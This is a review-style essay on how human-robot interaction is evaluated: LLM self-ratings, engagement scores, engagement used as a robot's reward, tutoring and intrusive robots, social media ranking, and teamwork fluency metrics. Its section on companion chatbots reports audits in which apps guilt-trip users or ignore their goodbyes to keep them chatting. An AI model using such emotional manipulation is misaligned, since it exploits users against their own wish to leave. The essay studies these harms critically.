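Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, gave the same 25 conversations to five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They translated the Swedish transcripts into English with Google Translate. They told each model in a prompt that it was the robot, then had it rate statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". Each model rated every conversation five times, giving 625 evaluations.

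The table compares the results with those of the human raters. It also includes VADER, a much simpler program that scores the positive and negative words in a text. Comfort is the strangeness answer with its scale reversed, so a high score should mean the conversation did not feel strange.

| User's own answer | Three human raters | Five language models | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.26 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.67 |
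| Satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Interest | 0.09 | 0.34 to 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Comfort | 0.42 | −0.67 to −0.44 | −0.27 |

On enjoyment, every language model's ratings correlated more strongly with the users' answers than the ratings of three trained people who could see and hear the users. This is surprising, but the comparison is rough. The human figures are rank correlations and the others are Pearson correlations. The human raters also gave one overall enjoyment score, which Irfan and colleagues compared with all four answers, while the language models rated a matching statement for each answer.

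The figure of 0.72 needs some caution because it is the best result of five models and comes from 25 people, a sample that gives a plausible range of about 0.45 to 0.87. The 625 evaluations don't narrow this range, because asking the same model the same question about the same conversation mostly produces the same answer. The intraclass correlation between repetitions ranged from 0.82 to at least 0.99, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy.

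VADER, a program that scores words without following the conversation, reached 0.67 for enjoyment, so much of the language models' success may come from detecting how positive the words were. This might also explain why the models did better than the human raters. Somebody who speaks politely to a robot may also be polite about it on a questionnaire, and a transcript records the polite words but omits sounds such as sighs. Lockwood and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they accept that the wish to give a socially acceptable answer can influence users' own reports.

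The researchers varied the order of the questions, the description of the robot's persona and the randomness of the model's output, and none of these changes significantly affected the pattern of correlations. They also generated artificial conversations that varied in mood and length, and length had no detectable main effect on the ratings. These checks make it unlikely that the results are an accident of one prompt.

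### The comfort result

The negative correlations for comfort are the paper's main finding. Taken at face value, they mean that the stranger people found the conversation, the more comfortable the models rated them. Lockwood and colleagues conclude that the models confuse engagement with comfort. People who found the robot strange often talked about how new and curious the experience was, and the models treated that curiosity as a good sign.

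A more mundane possibility is that someone reversed the strangeness scores one time too many or too few. Irfan and colleagues found that comfort went together with satisfaction, fun and interest in the same group of users, and that their raters' enjoyment scores rose with comfort. A language model that tracks enjoyment well should therefore get comfort roughly right too. Instead, all five models' scores correlated negatively with comfort. So did the word-counting program's, though that correlation was not statistically significant.

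The artificial conversations don't remove this doubt. Their moods ranged from happy to hostile, and the happier the conversation, the lower the models' ratings on the strangeness item. Lockwood and colleagues count this as a repeat of the failure. But if the item asked how strange the conversation felt, a sensible rater would also give the hostile conversations the highest scores. The users' average comfort score doesn't help either, because it was 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and reversing the scale would leave it unchanged. The finding could still be correct, but the raw scores need to be checked before anyone relies on it.

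The live pilot provides separate evidence because it compared ratings of strangeness directly. Four members of the laboratory each talked for about eight minutes to Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The person and the model both rated the conversation after every turn and again at the end, without seeing each other's ratings. Two participants discussed consciousness and souls with the robot. At the end, each gave their conversation the maximum strangeness rating of 5, while the model gave both conversations 1. A third participant talked about personal worries, and the two ratings were close (2 and 1).

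The fourth participant played a guessing game and then announced, "I don't want to talk to you." The model lowered its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 and raised its strangeness rating from 1 to 3. Both changes were correct but easy to make. Over all four conversations, the model's and the participants' enjoyment ratings both averaged 4.5, while the model's strangeness ratings averaged 2.25 points too low. Four colleagues of the researchers are far too few to estimate a correlation, but their ratings show that a person can enjoy a conversation, find it very strange and never say so.

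A transcript doesn't capture feelings that people neither state nor reveal through their choice of words. It also omits tone, pauses and facial expressions, and machine translation may have removed some hints of discomfort. Lockwood and colleagues tried adding emotion labels and pictures of faces in the transcript study, but neither improved the comfort ratings. A language model had inferred the labels, and an image generator had produced the faces to match them, so neither contained any information from a camera. In the live pilot, the model received real photographs of the two people who discussed souls, but it still failed to detect how strange they found the conversation.

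Agreement on enjoyment doesn't guarantee agreement on other things a developer may care about, such as whether people will come back. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions*, Kang, Freitas and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people about Nadine, a humanoid robot, before and after they talked to it. On average, people found the robot more pleasant and less creepy afterwards, but neither change reliably predicted who wanted to talk to it again (correlations of 0.22 and −0.06). How interesting people found the conversation was a much better predictor (0.68), although each person gave both answers on the same form, which tends to raise a correlation.

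### Predicting the verdict directly

A model can learn to estimate what users think from their own answers, instead of from the observer labels used to train engagement models. Miyoshi, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction via Multi-Instance Learning*, with 22 participants, nearly all young men. Each participant had ten short conversations with remote-controlled robots and filled in a 15-item questionnaire after each one, which produced 220 sets of answers.

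A user gives one verdict on a conversation that contains good and bad moments, and nobody has marked which moments affected it. To handle this, Miyoshi and colleagues used *multi-instance learning*, in which a model receives many short pieces of a recording but only one label for the whole set. Their model divides the video of the user's face and the audio of the user's voice into 16 segments each, extracts features from each segment, and learns how to combine them to predict the verdict.

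The researchers tested the model only on people it had not been trained on. On average, it predicted the exact answer on a seven-point scale 35.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. When they grouped the answers into negative, neutral and positive, its accuracy was at least 70%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They also asked seven people to watch videos of 12 of the participants and guess their answers. After seeing two participants' videos along with their real answers, the seven people guessed correctly about 23% of the time on the seven-point scale and 64% on the three-point scale. For the same 12 participants, the model was correct about 33% and 70% of the time.

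The comparison with random guessing is too generous to the model. The neutral group covers three of the seven points, and if 60% of answers fell there, a program that always predicted "neutral" would be right 60% of the time. The paper doesn't report that program's accuracy. The evaluators were also at a disadvantage, because they had two people to learn from and the model had about sixteen.

The design of the conversations may have helped the model too. The five scenarios meant to go badly all used one robot, and the five meant to go well all used another, which sang and danced. If the model could identify the robot from a user's face and voice, that would have made the user's answers much easier to predict. Miyoshi and colleagues expected the difference between the robots to have little effect, but the experiment can't show that. Accuracy was lower, at around 30%, for many of the questions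 about satisfaction and conversation quality, which are probably the ones a developer would most like to predict.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to infer how well a task was going from observers' facial reactions. They recorded these reactions while an agent performed a training task with a deliberately flawed policy. They then trained a network to link the reactions to facts about the task, such as the agent's latest reward or whether its action was the best available.

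The network could infer from recorded faces which events in the training task were better than others, and it could use live reactions to improve the agent's policy. It also transferred to a different setting, where it evaluated the movements of a robot handling objects. This is closer to what an overseer needs than a general engagement score, because it connects a reaction to something the robot did. But the labels come from the task, not from the person watching. If the task's reward ignored spilled coffee, the network would learn to treat a wince at the spill as irrelevant to performance.

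Other researchers predict people's judgements of how a robot moves. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) describes a dataset in which people in virtual reality followed a simulated robot through a warehouse and rated how well it guided them. Models can use the paths taken and features of the surroundings to predict how competent people thought the robot was. The person's face isn't strictly necessary for this prediction, because almost anyone will think a robot incompetent if it sets off in the wrong direction.

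*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) reports a model that predicts perceived competence, and what people think the robot intends, better than the best earlier supervised model. The model represents how factors influence one another, so it can suggest what the robot could have done differently. The paper reports that these alternatives raised the perceived competence of poorly rated navigation by 83%. Perceived competence is closer to an overseer's verdict than engagement is, but a robot can seem to know where it is going and still take a route the overseer would forbid.

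The same paper cites work by Zhang, Candon and Vázquez on self-annotation, a way to match people's spontaneous reactions with the feedback they give deliberately. *REACT* (2024) provides two datasets for studying that match, with nonverbal reactions and explicit evaluations from people taking part in a task with a robot. Its analyses suggest that nonverbal signals may become more muted as an interaction goes on. An overseer who has watched a robot spill coffee many times may no longer react visibly, so a blank face late in an interaction may need a different reading from one at the start.

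## What happens when engagement becomes the goal

A robot that can compute an engagement score while it works can also learn from it. It records each action and the score that followed. After many interactions, it can estimate which actions tend to lead to high scores, and it chooses those more often. This saves people the work of rating interactions, but it also leaves the robot without human feedback on whether they were good.

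### The museum guide

In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) used engagement as a reward for Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around an archaeology gallery in Lincoln, England. The engagement score came from the model that Del Duchetto and colleagues had trained to match annotators' dial readings.

Lindsey originally showed the exhibits in a fixed order and let visitors choose whether to hear more about each one. It gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. In December 2021 the researchers let the robot choose the order of the exhibits and when to give the extra detail.

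After each action, such as describing an exhibit, the robot averaged the engagement score over that action and classed it as low, medium or high. It then drew its reward at random from the matching third of the scale from 0 to 1, so the reward averaged 1/6 for low engagement, 1/2 for medium and 5/6 for high. The learning algorithm counted what had followed each action in each situation and used the counts to estimate the total reward for the rest of the tour. It added a bonus for rarely tried actions so that the robot would keep exploring.

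The robot learned in this way for eight weeks. Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the rate of completed tours rose by over 30%. The researchers then brought back the fixed tour for two weeks, and both figures returned to roughly their old levels. This makes it less likely that the gains came from visitors becoming more patient after the COVID lockdowns.

Oddly, the average engagement score was lower during the learning weeks than before or after them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks made engagement harder to detect. But the score rose again when the fixed tour returned, so masks can explain the whole pattern only if fewer people were wearing them by then. Or the robot may have lowered the average by keeping bored visitors who would previously have left.

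The researchers point out that their reward favours longer tours. The reward is always positive, so each extra action adds to the total. Ten actions with bored visitors earn about 1.7 on average, the same as two actions with fascinated ones.

The study reports no survey of visitors' opinions, so it can't show whether people who stayed longer had a better time. Visitors were free to walk away, so their staying is some evidence that they wanted to. But under the old policy, visitors asked for more detail if they were interested. The learned policy removed those requests, which were probably better evidence of interest than a score computed from a camera image.

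### Attention and learning

Researchers can use test scores to evaluate a tutoring robot. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction*, a 2024 paper on how children's development affects their use of robots, reports that robots make lessons much more engaging but don't yet produce consistent learning gains. It argues that learning gains should be the most important measure.

In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015) taught prime numbers to children aged 7 and 8. One group learned from a touchscreen alone. Another was taught with the same script by a Nao robot that avoided the child's gaze and gestured at the wrong moments. A third was taught by a social version of the robot, which looked back at the child, used the child's name and gave extra practice on weak points. The children sorted 12 numbers into prime and not prime before and after the lesson. Comparison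 with a fourth group of 11 children, who practised division without any lessons, confirmed that the lessons worked.

The effect size in the table is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains, which can be calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Group | Children | Score before | Score after | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 11 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
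| Asocial robot | 11 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Social robot | 12 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Children looked at the social robot for 12.9 seconds per minute and at the asocial one for 8.9, a significant difference. The social robot would therefore score higher on any engagement measure that counts gaze, but only the children with the asocial robot improved significantly.

The paper doesn't test one robot's gains against the other's, but its reported figures allow a rough comparison. The social robot's gains were smaller by about 0.8 of a mark out of 12, with a t-value of about 0.7, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. About 45% more gaze therefore brought no detectable improvement in learning, but this isn't good evidence that the social robot taught less well.

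Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the social robot distracted the children. During the lesson on primes, the worked examples were on the screen, but children with the social robot spent 26.9 seconds of each minute looking at the robot, compared with 17.0 for children with the asocial one. The explanation is plausible, but the asocial robot also gave twice as many reminders of the division lessons. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because children who received fewer reminders from the social robot tended to improve more. But that robot gave reminders only after mistakes, so the children who received fewer reminders had also made fewer mistakes.

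Later work by the same group is more favourable to social robots. In his 2017 thesis, *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, Kennedy found that behaviours that create a sense of closeness tend to increase learning. But adding more of them was not enough, because the cues also had to fit together.

If learning is the goal, a robot could aim for only the kind of engagement that goes with learning. *What if Social Robots Look for Productive Engagement?* (Nasir, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) defines *productive engagement* as the level of engagement that maximises learning, so a student can be too engaged as well as not engaged enough. The paper cites a study in which apprentices used a tabletop model of a warehouse. They did better at the task than those who used pencil and paper but learned no more, because they were too busy moving things around to reflect. The designers then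 added interruptions to reduce engagement.

To find out what productive engagement looks like, Nasir and colleagues recorded 68 students working in pairs with a robot. They grouped students by their speech, gaze, expressions and actions on the task, and examined how these related to learning and performance. They could therefore label engagement by what students learned, without needing annotators to judge how interested anyone looked.

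A robot can't necessarily raise engagement just because it has a better measure of it. In *Social robots as skilled ignorant peers for supporting learning*, Nasir, Bruno and Dillenbourg (2024) tested two robots with 136 students. One robot made suggestions at random times, while the other used the student's behaviour and live productive-engagement score to decide when to step in and what to suggest. Productive-engagement scores correlated with learning, but they were higher with the robot that made suggestions at random times.

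### Attention and comfort

A robot can also get attention by demanding it. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to play a nurse in a simulated hospital storeroom and prepare a tray for a patient. Everyone did the task twice, with a different version of the same robot each time. The researchers wrote the rules for both versions by hand, so neither had learned its behaviour from a reward.

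The insistent version followed the person around and offered help whenever they moved or turned. If they spoke while facing away, it might reply, "I would appreciate it if you look at me when we are talking." The restrained version kept its distance unless the person asked for help or seemed to need it, and answered no matter which way they were facing.

Participants rated the insistent robot as much more intrusive (2.88 compared with 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5), a large effect of about 0.85 standard deviations of the paired differences. But they rated their own engagement nearly the same (3.64 and 3.57), so even a perfect measure of how engaged people felt would not have detected the intrusion.

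A score computed from cameras might have rewarded it. The robot relied on the usual cues of head direction, torso direction and distance, so a robot trained to raise its score could learn to follow people around and scold them for looking away.

Time spent would also have been misleading. People took longer with the restrained robot (342 seconds compared with 303) and spoke to it more often. But those who spent longer with it tended to find the experience less pleasant and the robot less intelligent. Some felt unsupported and had to do more for themselves.

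People did not clearly prefer the less intrusive robot. Fourteen preferred the insistent version, fifteen preferred the restrained one and three had no preference. Some who chose the insistent robot agreed that it was intrusive but liked the company. A developer who minimised intrusiveness would disappoint them, so measuring intrusiveness is also an incomplete substitute for asking people what they want.

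### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

Spending time together is much of the purpose of a companion robot, so people can easily mistake usage for benefit. The manufacturer can count conversations from the robot's logs, but measuring loneliness and wellbeing requires asking the user. Preferably, an independent researcher does this before the robot arrives and again some months later, with a comparison group that has no robot. Usage can rise as loneliness increases, for example when someone who has just lost a partner talks to the robot more. It can also fall because the robot has helped, for instance by encouraging someone to join a choir.

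Companion chatbots, which have no robot body, show the same division. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many of the apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms. The evidence on loneliness comes from researchers. De Freitas and others had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can relieve it. In one data set from that work, 314 people had a 15-minute conversation every day for a week. Because the researchers fixed the session length, the result is not evidence that longer sessions would help more.

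The 2025 paper examines what chatbots do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations with six popular apps, then sent each app 200 goodbyes. Two of the researchers judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, never sent a manipulative reply. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it.

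The audit can't establish from the replies alone why the apps behave this way. Their makers usually earn more when people stay, and they could have trained the chatbots for engagement or deliberately programmed the behaviour, but the models could also have picked it up from their training text.

An experiment with 1,161 adults tested whether the tactics work. Participants chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. When the bot replied with a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for about 98 seconds. When it pretended to grab them by the arm, they sent an average of 1.59 more messages.

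Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the messages after all five kinds of manipulation. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. About 75% of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, but a usage log counts each repeated goodbye as another message.

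The participants were paid and told to say goodbye, so many of them had no pressing reason to leave. People who needed to be somewhere would probably be harder to delay. The tactics may also backfire on the companies. In another experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

### A feed that people say they don't quite want

Social media is a second comparison from outside robotics, with many more users. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose posts by predicting which ones each person would engage with, for example by replying to them or lingering on them. The company's experiments had found that this kept people on the site longer than showing the latest posts from accounts they followed.

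In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets from each version of the feed for 806 users. They mixed the tweets together and asked each user whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, people rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Anyone who checked only the overall figure would have thought engagement was a weak but usable guide to what people wanted. A robot's developer could make the same mistake by averaging over many dull interactions and a few upsetting ones.

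Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by their stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. The proportion of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real feed built this way might do better. Still, giving users what they ask for doesn't always produce something other people would approve of, and a robot that does what its user asks may not satisfy a separate overseer.

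### A model of wanting one more

Companies may push engagement because it makes money, but the problem can arise even without that motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes an online platform whose operators want to help users but can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares them to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

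In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as what the person really wants. The user consumes items one at a time. An item is worth $v$ on average for as long as the considered side is interested, and consuming it costs $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, the considered side remains interested with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but each one still has a probability $p$ of tempting the impulsive side to take another. The expected net benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

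$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the time when the person wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they can't stop. If $S$ would be negative, the person stays away.

The table sets $W = 1$ and varies the content.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $v$ | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
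| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder to stop, and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Nearly impossible to stop | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes raise the visit from five items to six, so they look the same to the platform, but two of them help the user and one makes the user worse off. If the platform keeps making the content harder to stop using without making it better, engagement rises to a peak of about 7.5 items, where the user's net benefit has fallen to zero. Up to that point, each change looks like an improvement to the platform, but beyond it the user quits.

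The fourth row shows why Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat all tempting content as bad. A joke may make a lecture both harder to leave and better.

The model is about online content, but it fits a guided tour fairly well if $p$ also includes the chance that a visitor stays for another exhibit because walking away from a talking robot feels rude. The polite goodbyes in the chatbot experiment suggest that this chance isn't negligible. Lindsey's visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits, which is close to the 20% increase from five items to six. The tour records don't show which of the three rows these visitors belong in.

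### When engagement is worth pursuing

One argument for pursuing engagement is that people can't benefit from a robot they ignore. A child who has stopped listening to a robot won't learn about prime numbers from it, and an exercise robot won't help a patient get stronger if the patient has put it in a cupboard.

Experiments support this. Nasir and colleagues describe a study by Szafir and Mutlu in which a robot used brain signals to detect when a student's attention was dropping, then raised its voice or gestured to regain it. The students recalled 43% more than the baseline. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) put robots in classrooms as learning companions and found that children learned more of an unfamiliar subject from a robot that adapted to them. The children also seemed to accept that robot more readily, so appeal and benefit can increase together.

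If a benefit depends on engagement, too little engagement is a problem, but more isn't necessarily better. This supports using the score to detect when engagement is too low. The robot in Szafir and Mutlu's study responded to drops in attention, and a separate test measured what students remembered. Responding to drops gives a robot no incentive to seek more attention once it has enough, but rewarding it for every extra second does.

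Even signs of disengagement need to be checked against how much students learn. Nasir and colleagues believe that some students who look disengaged and keep failing at a task learn more than those who seem to be succeeding. A robot that interrupts them to re-engage them could do harm.

Using engagement as a reward is easier to defend when people can leave easily and the robot can't make leaving awkward. Someone also has to measure the benefit again after training, because an engagement score that correlated with learning under the old policy may not do so under the new one. A museum could do this for a robot guide without much effort. It could alternate the learned tour with the fixed one from day to day and ask visitors on their way out, including those who left the tour early, whether it was too long and what they remember.

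## How fluency is computed and whether people perceive it

Unlike engagement scores, fluency measures don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a face or a voice, but the evidence is mixed on whether they match what people mean by good teamwork.

### The four measures

Most studies use four measures from the robotics researcher Guy Hoffman, who also wrote the fluency questionnaire mentioned earlier. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses each one as a percentage of the total task time:

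- *Human idle time* is the share of the task during which the person is not active.
- *Robot idle time* is the same share for the robot.
- *Concurrent activity* is the share during which both are active.
- *Functional delay* is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. It is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

Suppose a person and a robot take 60 seconds to prepare a takeaway coffee.

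| Seconds | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | Fetches an empty cup | Waits |
| 18–21 | Waits | Waits |
| 21–27 | Waits | Fills the cup |
| 27–32 | Reaches for the cup | Presses the lid on |
| 32–42 | Carries the cup to the counter | Waits |
| 42–46 | Waits | Waits |
| 46–60 | Waits | Bags the cup |

The robot works for 18 + 15 = 33 seconds, so its idle time is 27/60, or 45%. The person works for 11 + 14 = 25 seconds, so their idle time is 35/60, or 58%. They work at the same time only from second 27 to second 32, so concurrent activity is 5/60, or 8%.

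The work passes between the person and the robot three times. The person starts pouring 3 seconds after the robot delivers the cup (+3), the robot starts reaching 5 seconds before the person finishes with the lid (−5), and the person starts bagging 4 seconds after the cup reaches the counter (+4). The total functional delay is 2 seconds, or 3% of the minute. Nobody was working for 7 seconds, but the robot's early start subtracts 5 from the total.

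Studies also differ in which switches between person and robot they count toward functional delay. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) counts only the robot's delay in starting after the person has finished. By that definition, the same minute has a functional delay of −5 seconds, or −8%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

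### What counts as idle

Idle time also depends on what counts as being idle. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* computes human idle time from the instrument arms the surgeon controls, so a surgeon who stops to look at the wound counts as idle. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) counts only the time when users could have moved but didn't. Two team members marked these pauses in 452 videos and agreed well on the tenth of the data they both labelled (a kappa of 0.86, with a one-second tolerance). The study used the pauses to examine how people get used to a robot, so a long pause might reflect unease about the robot even if the timing of the work is fine.

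A robot's pauses are ambiguous too. The 2019 testbed paper notes that a robot may be idle because a rule for avoiding collisions with the person has stopped it. An overseer would want that pause, but it still adds to the robot's idle time.

Concurrent activity depends partly on how fast the robot is. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared ways of dividing work between a person and a robot. Under most of them, their activity overlapped more on a task that required close coordination than on one they could do separately, even though coordination usually involves waiting. The paper suggests that the robot was slower than the user at each action, which left fewer chances to overlap on the task they could do separately.

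*Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* points out that the measures cover only periods of activity, so all four figures for the coffee would be the same if the person had filled the cup with soup instead.

### Two additions

In *MAD-TN*, Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019) proposed two more measures. *Concurrent idleness* is the time when both partners are inactive, which is 7 seconds or 12% in the coffee example. *Resource delay* is the time from when one partner is ready to use something until it becomes available. If the person was ready to pour from the start, the cup's arrival at second 18 is a resource delay of 18 seconds. The functional delay for the same step is only 3 seconds, because it starts when the cup arrives. Resource delay is negative if the cup is ready before the person is.

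Isaacson and colleagues suspected that people would be frustrated if a robot blocked their progress. Functional delay would largely fail to capture this frustration, because it measures how promptly the person starts after the cup arrives, not how long they waited for it.

The measures are not independent of one another. Adding the two idle times counts the shared idle time twice and omits the time when both partners are working, so

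$$\text{human idle} + \text{robot idle} = 100\% + \text{concurrent idleness} - \text{concurrent activity}$$

For the coffee, this is 35 + 27 = 60 + 7 − 5 seconds. Changing one of these quantities means changing at least one other, so it is hard to design an experiment that isolates the effect of a single measure.

### What Hoffman's observers saw

Hoffman's questionnaire is the usual criterion for perceived fluency. Only two of the eight statements listed in the HRI Scale Database mention fluency, namely that the team worked fluently together and that the robot contributed to the fluency of the collaboration. The other six are that the robot was committed to the team's success, that it made an important contribution to the team, that it was unintelligent, that it was uncooperative, that it was untrustworthy, and that the human was the most important member of the team. A later six-item scale,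 described in *Exploring Subjective Well-Being in Human-Machine Interaction*, separates the worker's feelings, the robot's contribution and the harmony of the team.

In 2019 Hoffman tested the four measures against this questionnaire. Online participants watched a simulated human and a simulated robot take turns moving objects in a shared workspace. Perceived fluency was significantly correlated with human idle time and functional delay but not with robot idle time or concurrent activity. Isaacson and colleagues report that functional delay had the strongest correlation. Later papers sometimes describe the result too broadly. For example, the 2022 paper on Bayesian inference credits Hoffman with finding strong correlations for functional delay and "idle times", although the correlation for robot idle time wasn't significant.

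Surprisingly, Hoffman's observers saw more fluency when the human waited longer, according to *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023). Hoffman speculated that they regarded the waiting as a welcome chance to rest. Alternatively, observers may have liked seeing the robot do more, since the human in a turn-taking task waits mostly while the robot works. But then robot idle time should also have affected perceived fluency.

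Weiss and colleagues are inconsistent about whether human idle time is linked to fluency. Their introduction and hypothesis describe a significant link, but their summary refers to "previous findings" that there was none. The summary is probably wrong, because Isaacson and colleagues also report a significant correlation.

Researchers who measure human idle time also disagree on whether less or more of it is better. *Grip-that-there* and the surgical study treat low idle time as a sign of good collaboration, while *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) treats an increase as an improvement.

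### A real robot on video

Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a person working beside Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. They made five sets of three videos. Four sets were each meant to vary one measure, and the other varied both concurrent activity and concurrent idleness. Each online observer watched two sets and rated Hoffman's statements after every video, with "untrustworthy" changed to "trustworthy". Between 49 and 53 people rated each set.

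The researchers reported their results as *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the ratings are ten times as likely if the video affected them as if it didn't, and the researchers treat anything higher as strong evidence of an effect. A factor of 1 means the ratings are equally likely either way, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if the video had no effect. The table gives the clearest result for each set.

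| Measure | Range in the videos | Clearest change in the ratings | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 73.4% to 86.0% | Human seemed more important when less idle | 6.7 |
| Functional delay | −5.0% to 7.7% | Robot seemed more cooperative with less delay | 1.5 |
| Robot idle time | 44.4% to 52.7% | Team seemed more fluent when robot was less idle | 2.1 |
| Concurrent activity and concurrent idleness | 28.2% to 48.8% and 3.3% to 5.1% | Team seemed more fluent with more activity and less idleness | 18.5 |
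| Resource delay | 5.8% to 24.0% | Team seemed more fluent with less delay | 2.1 |

In 33 of the 40 comparisons (eight statements for each of five sets), the evidence favoured no difference between the videos, though sometimes only weakly. Weiss and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier simulated work, but that seems to overstate the agreement. Hoffman's correlation for human idle time was not replicated, and there was only weak evidence, on two statements, for his correlation for functional delay.

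The pattern of the seven exceptions is more encouraging. Three of them concern the most direct statement, that the team worked fluently together, and all three changed in the direction we would expect if these measures capture fluency. Averaging all eight statements into one score would have diluted these effects with questions about the robot's intelligence and trustworthiness.

The strongest result, the Bayes factor of 18.5, has at least two possible causes. The researchers varied concurrent activity and concurrent idleness together to keep the videos realistic, since they expect the two to go together in most real teams. They interpret the result as an effect of concurrent idleness, but concurrent idleness fell by only 1.8 percentage points, while concurrent activity rose by 20.6. In a one-minute video, that is about one second less of simultaneous waiting and twelve seconds more of simultaneous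 work. The increase in concurrent activity seems the more likely cause, although viewers may notice even a brief moment when everything stops.

A third possible cause is that observers preferred a team that spent less time idle, whichever partner was idle. By the equation above, the two partners' idle times must have added up to about 77% in the first video and 55% in the last. To separate the first two causes, researchers could add pauses to a video while keeping the proportion of overlapping work fixed, but by the same equation this would still change at least one partner's idle time.

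The narrow ranges also limit what we can conclude from the other results. In the videos that varied human idle time, the person was idle for at least 73% of the task, and observers might respond quite differently to a team in which the person hardly ever waits. Robot idle time varied by only 8 points, so the weak evidence for an effect doesn't show that robot idle time is unimportant.

### People who worked with the robot

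A late robot may hold up the person working with it, but not an observer. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted items with a robot, sometimes taking turns and sometimes working simultaneously. The participants found simultaneous work more fluent, which the researchers attribute mainly to less human idle time. Hoffman's observers thought the opposite. But simultaneous work also increases concurrent activity, so this study can't easily separate the causes either.

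The same researchers predicted perceived fluency from participants' heartbeats with 90% accuracy, which would give a robot another proxy. However, ratings and heart signals also changed when people had to do more of the work, so the model may partly have been detecting how busy they were.

Another way to improve teamwork is to change how the robot moves. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) studied whether team fluency changes when a robot adapts its motion to the person. They also asked about satisfaction, safety and comfort, which a timeline does not record.

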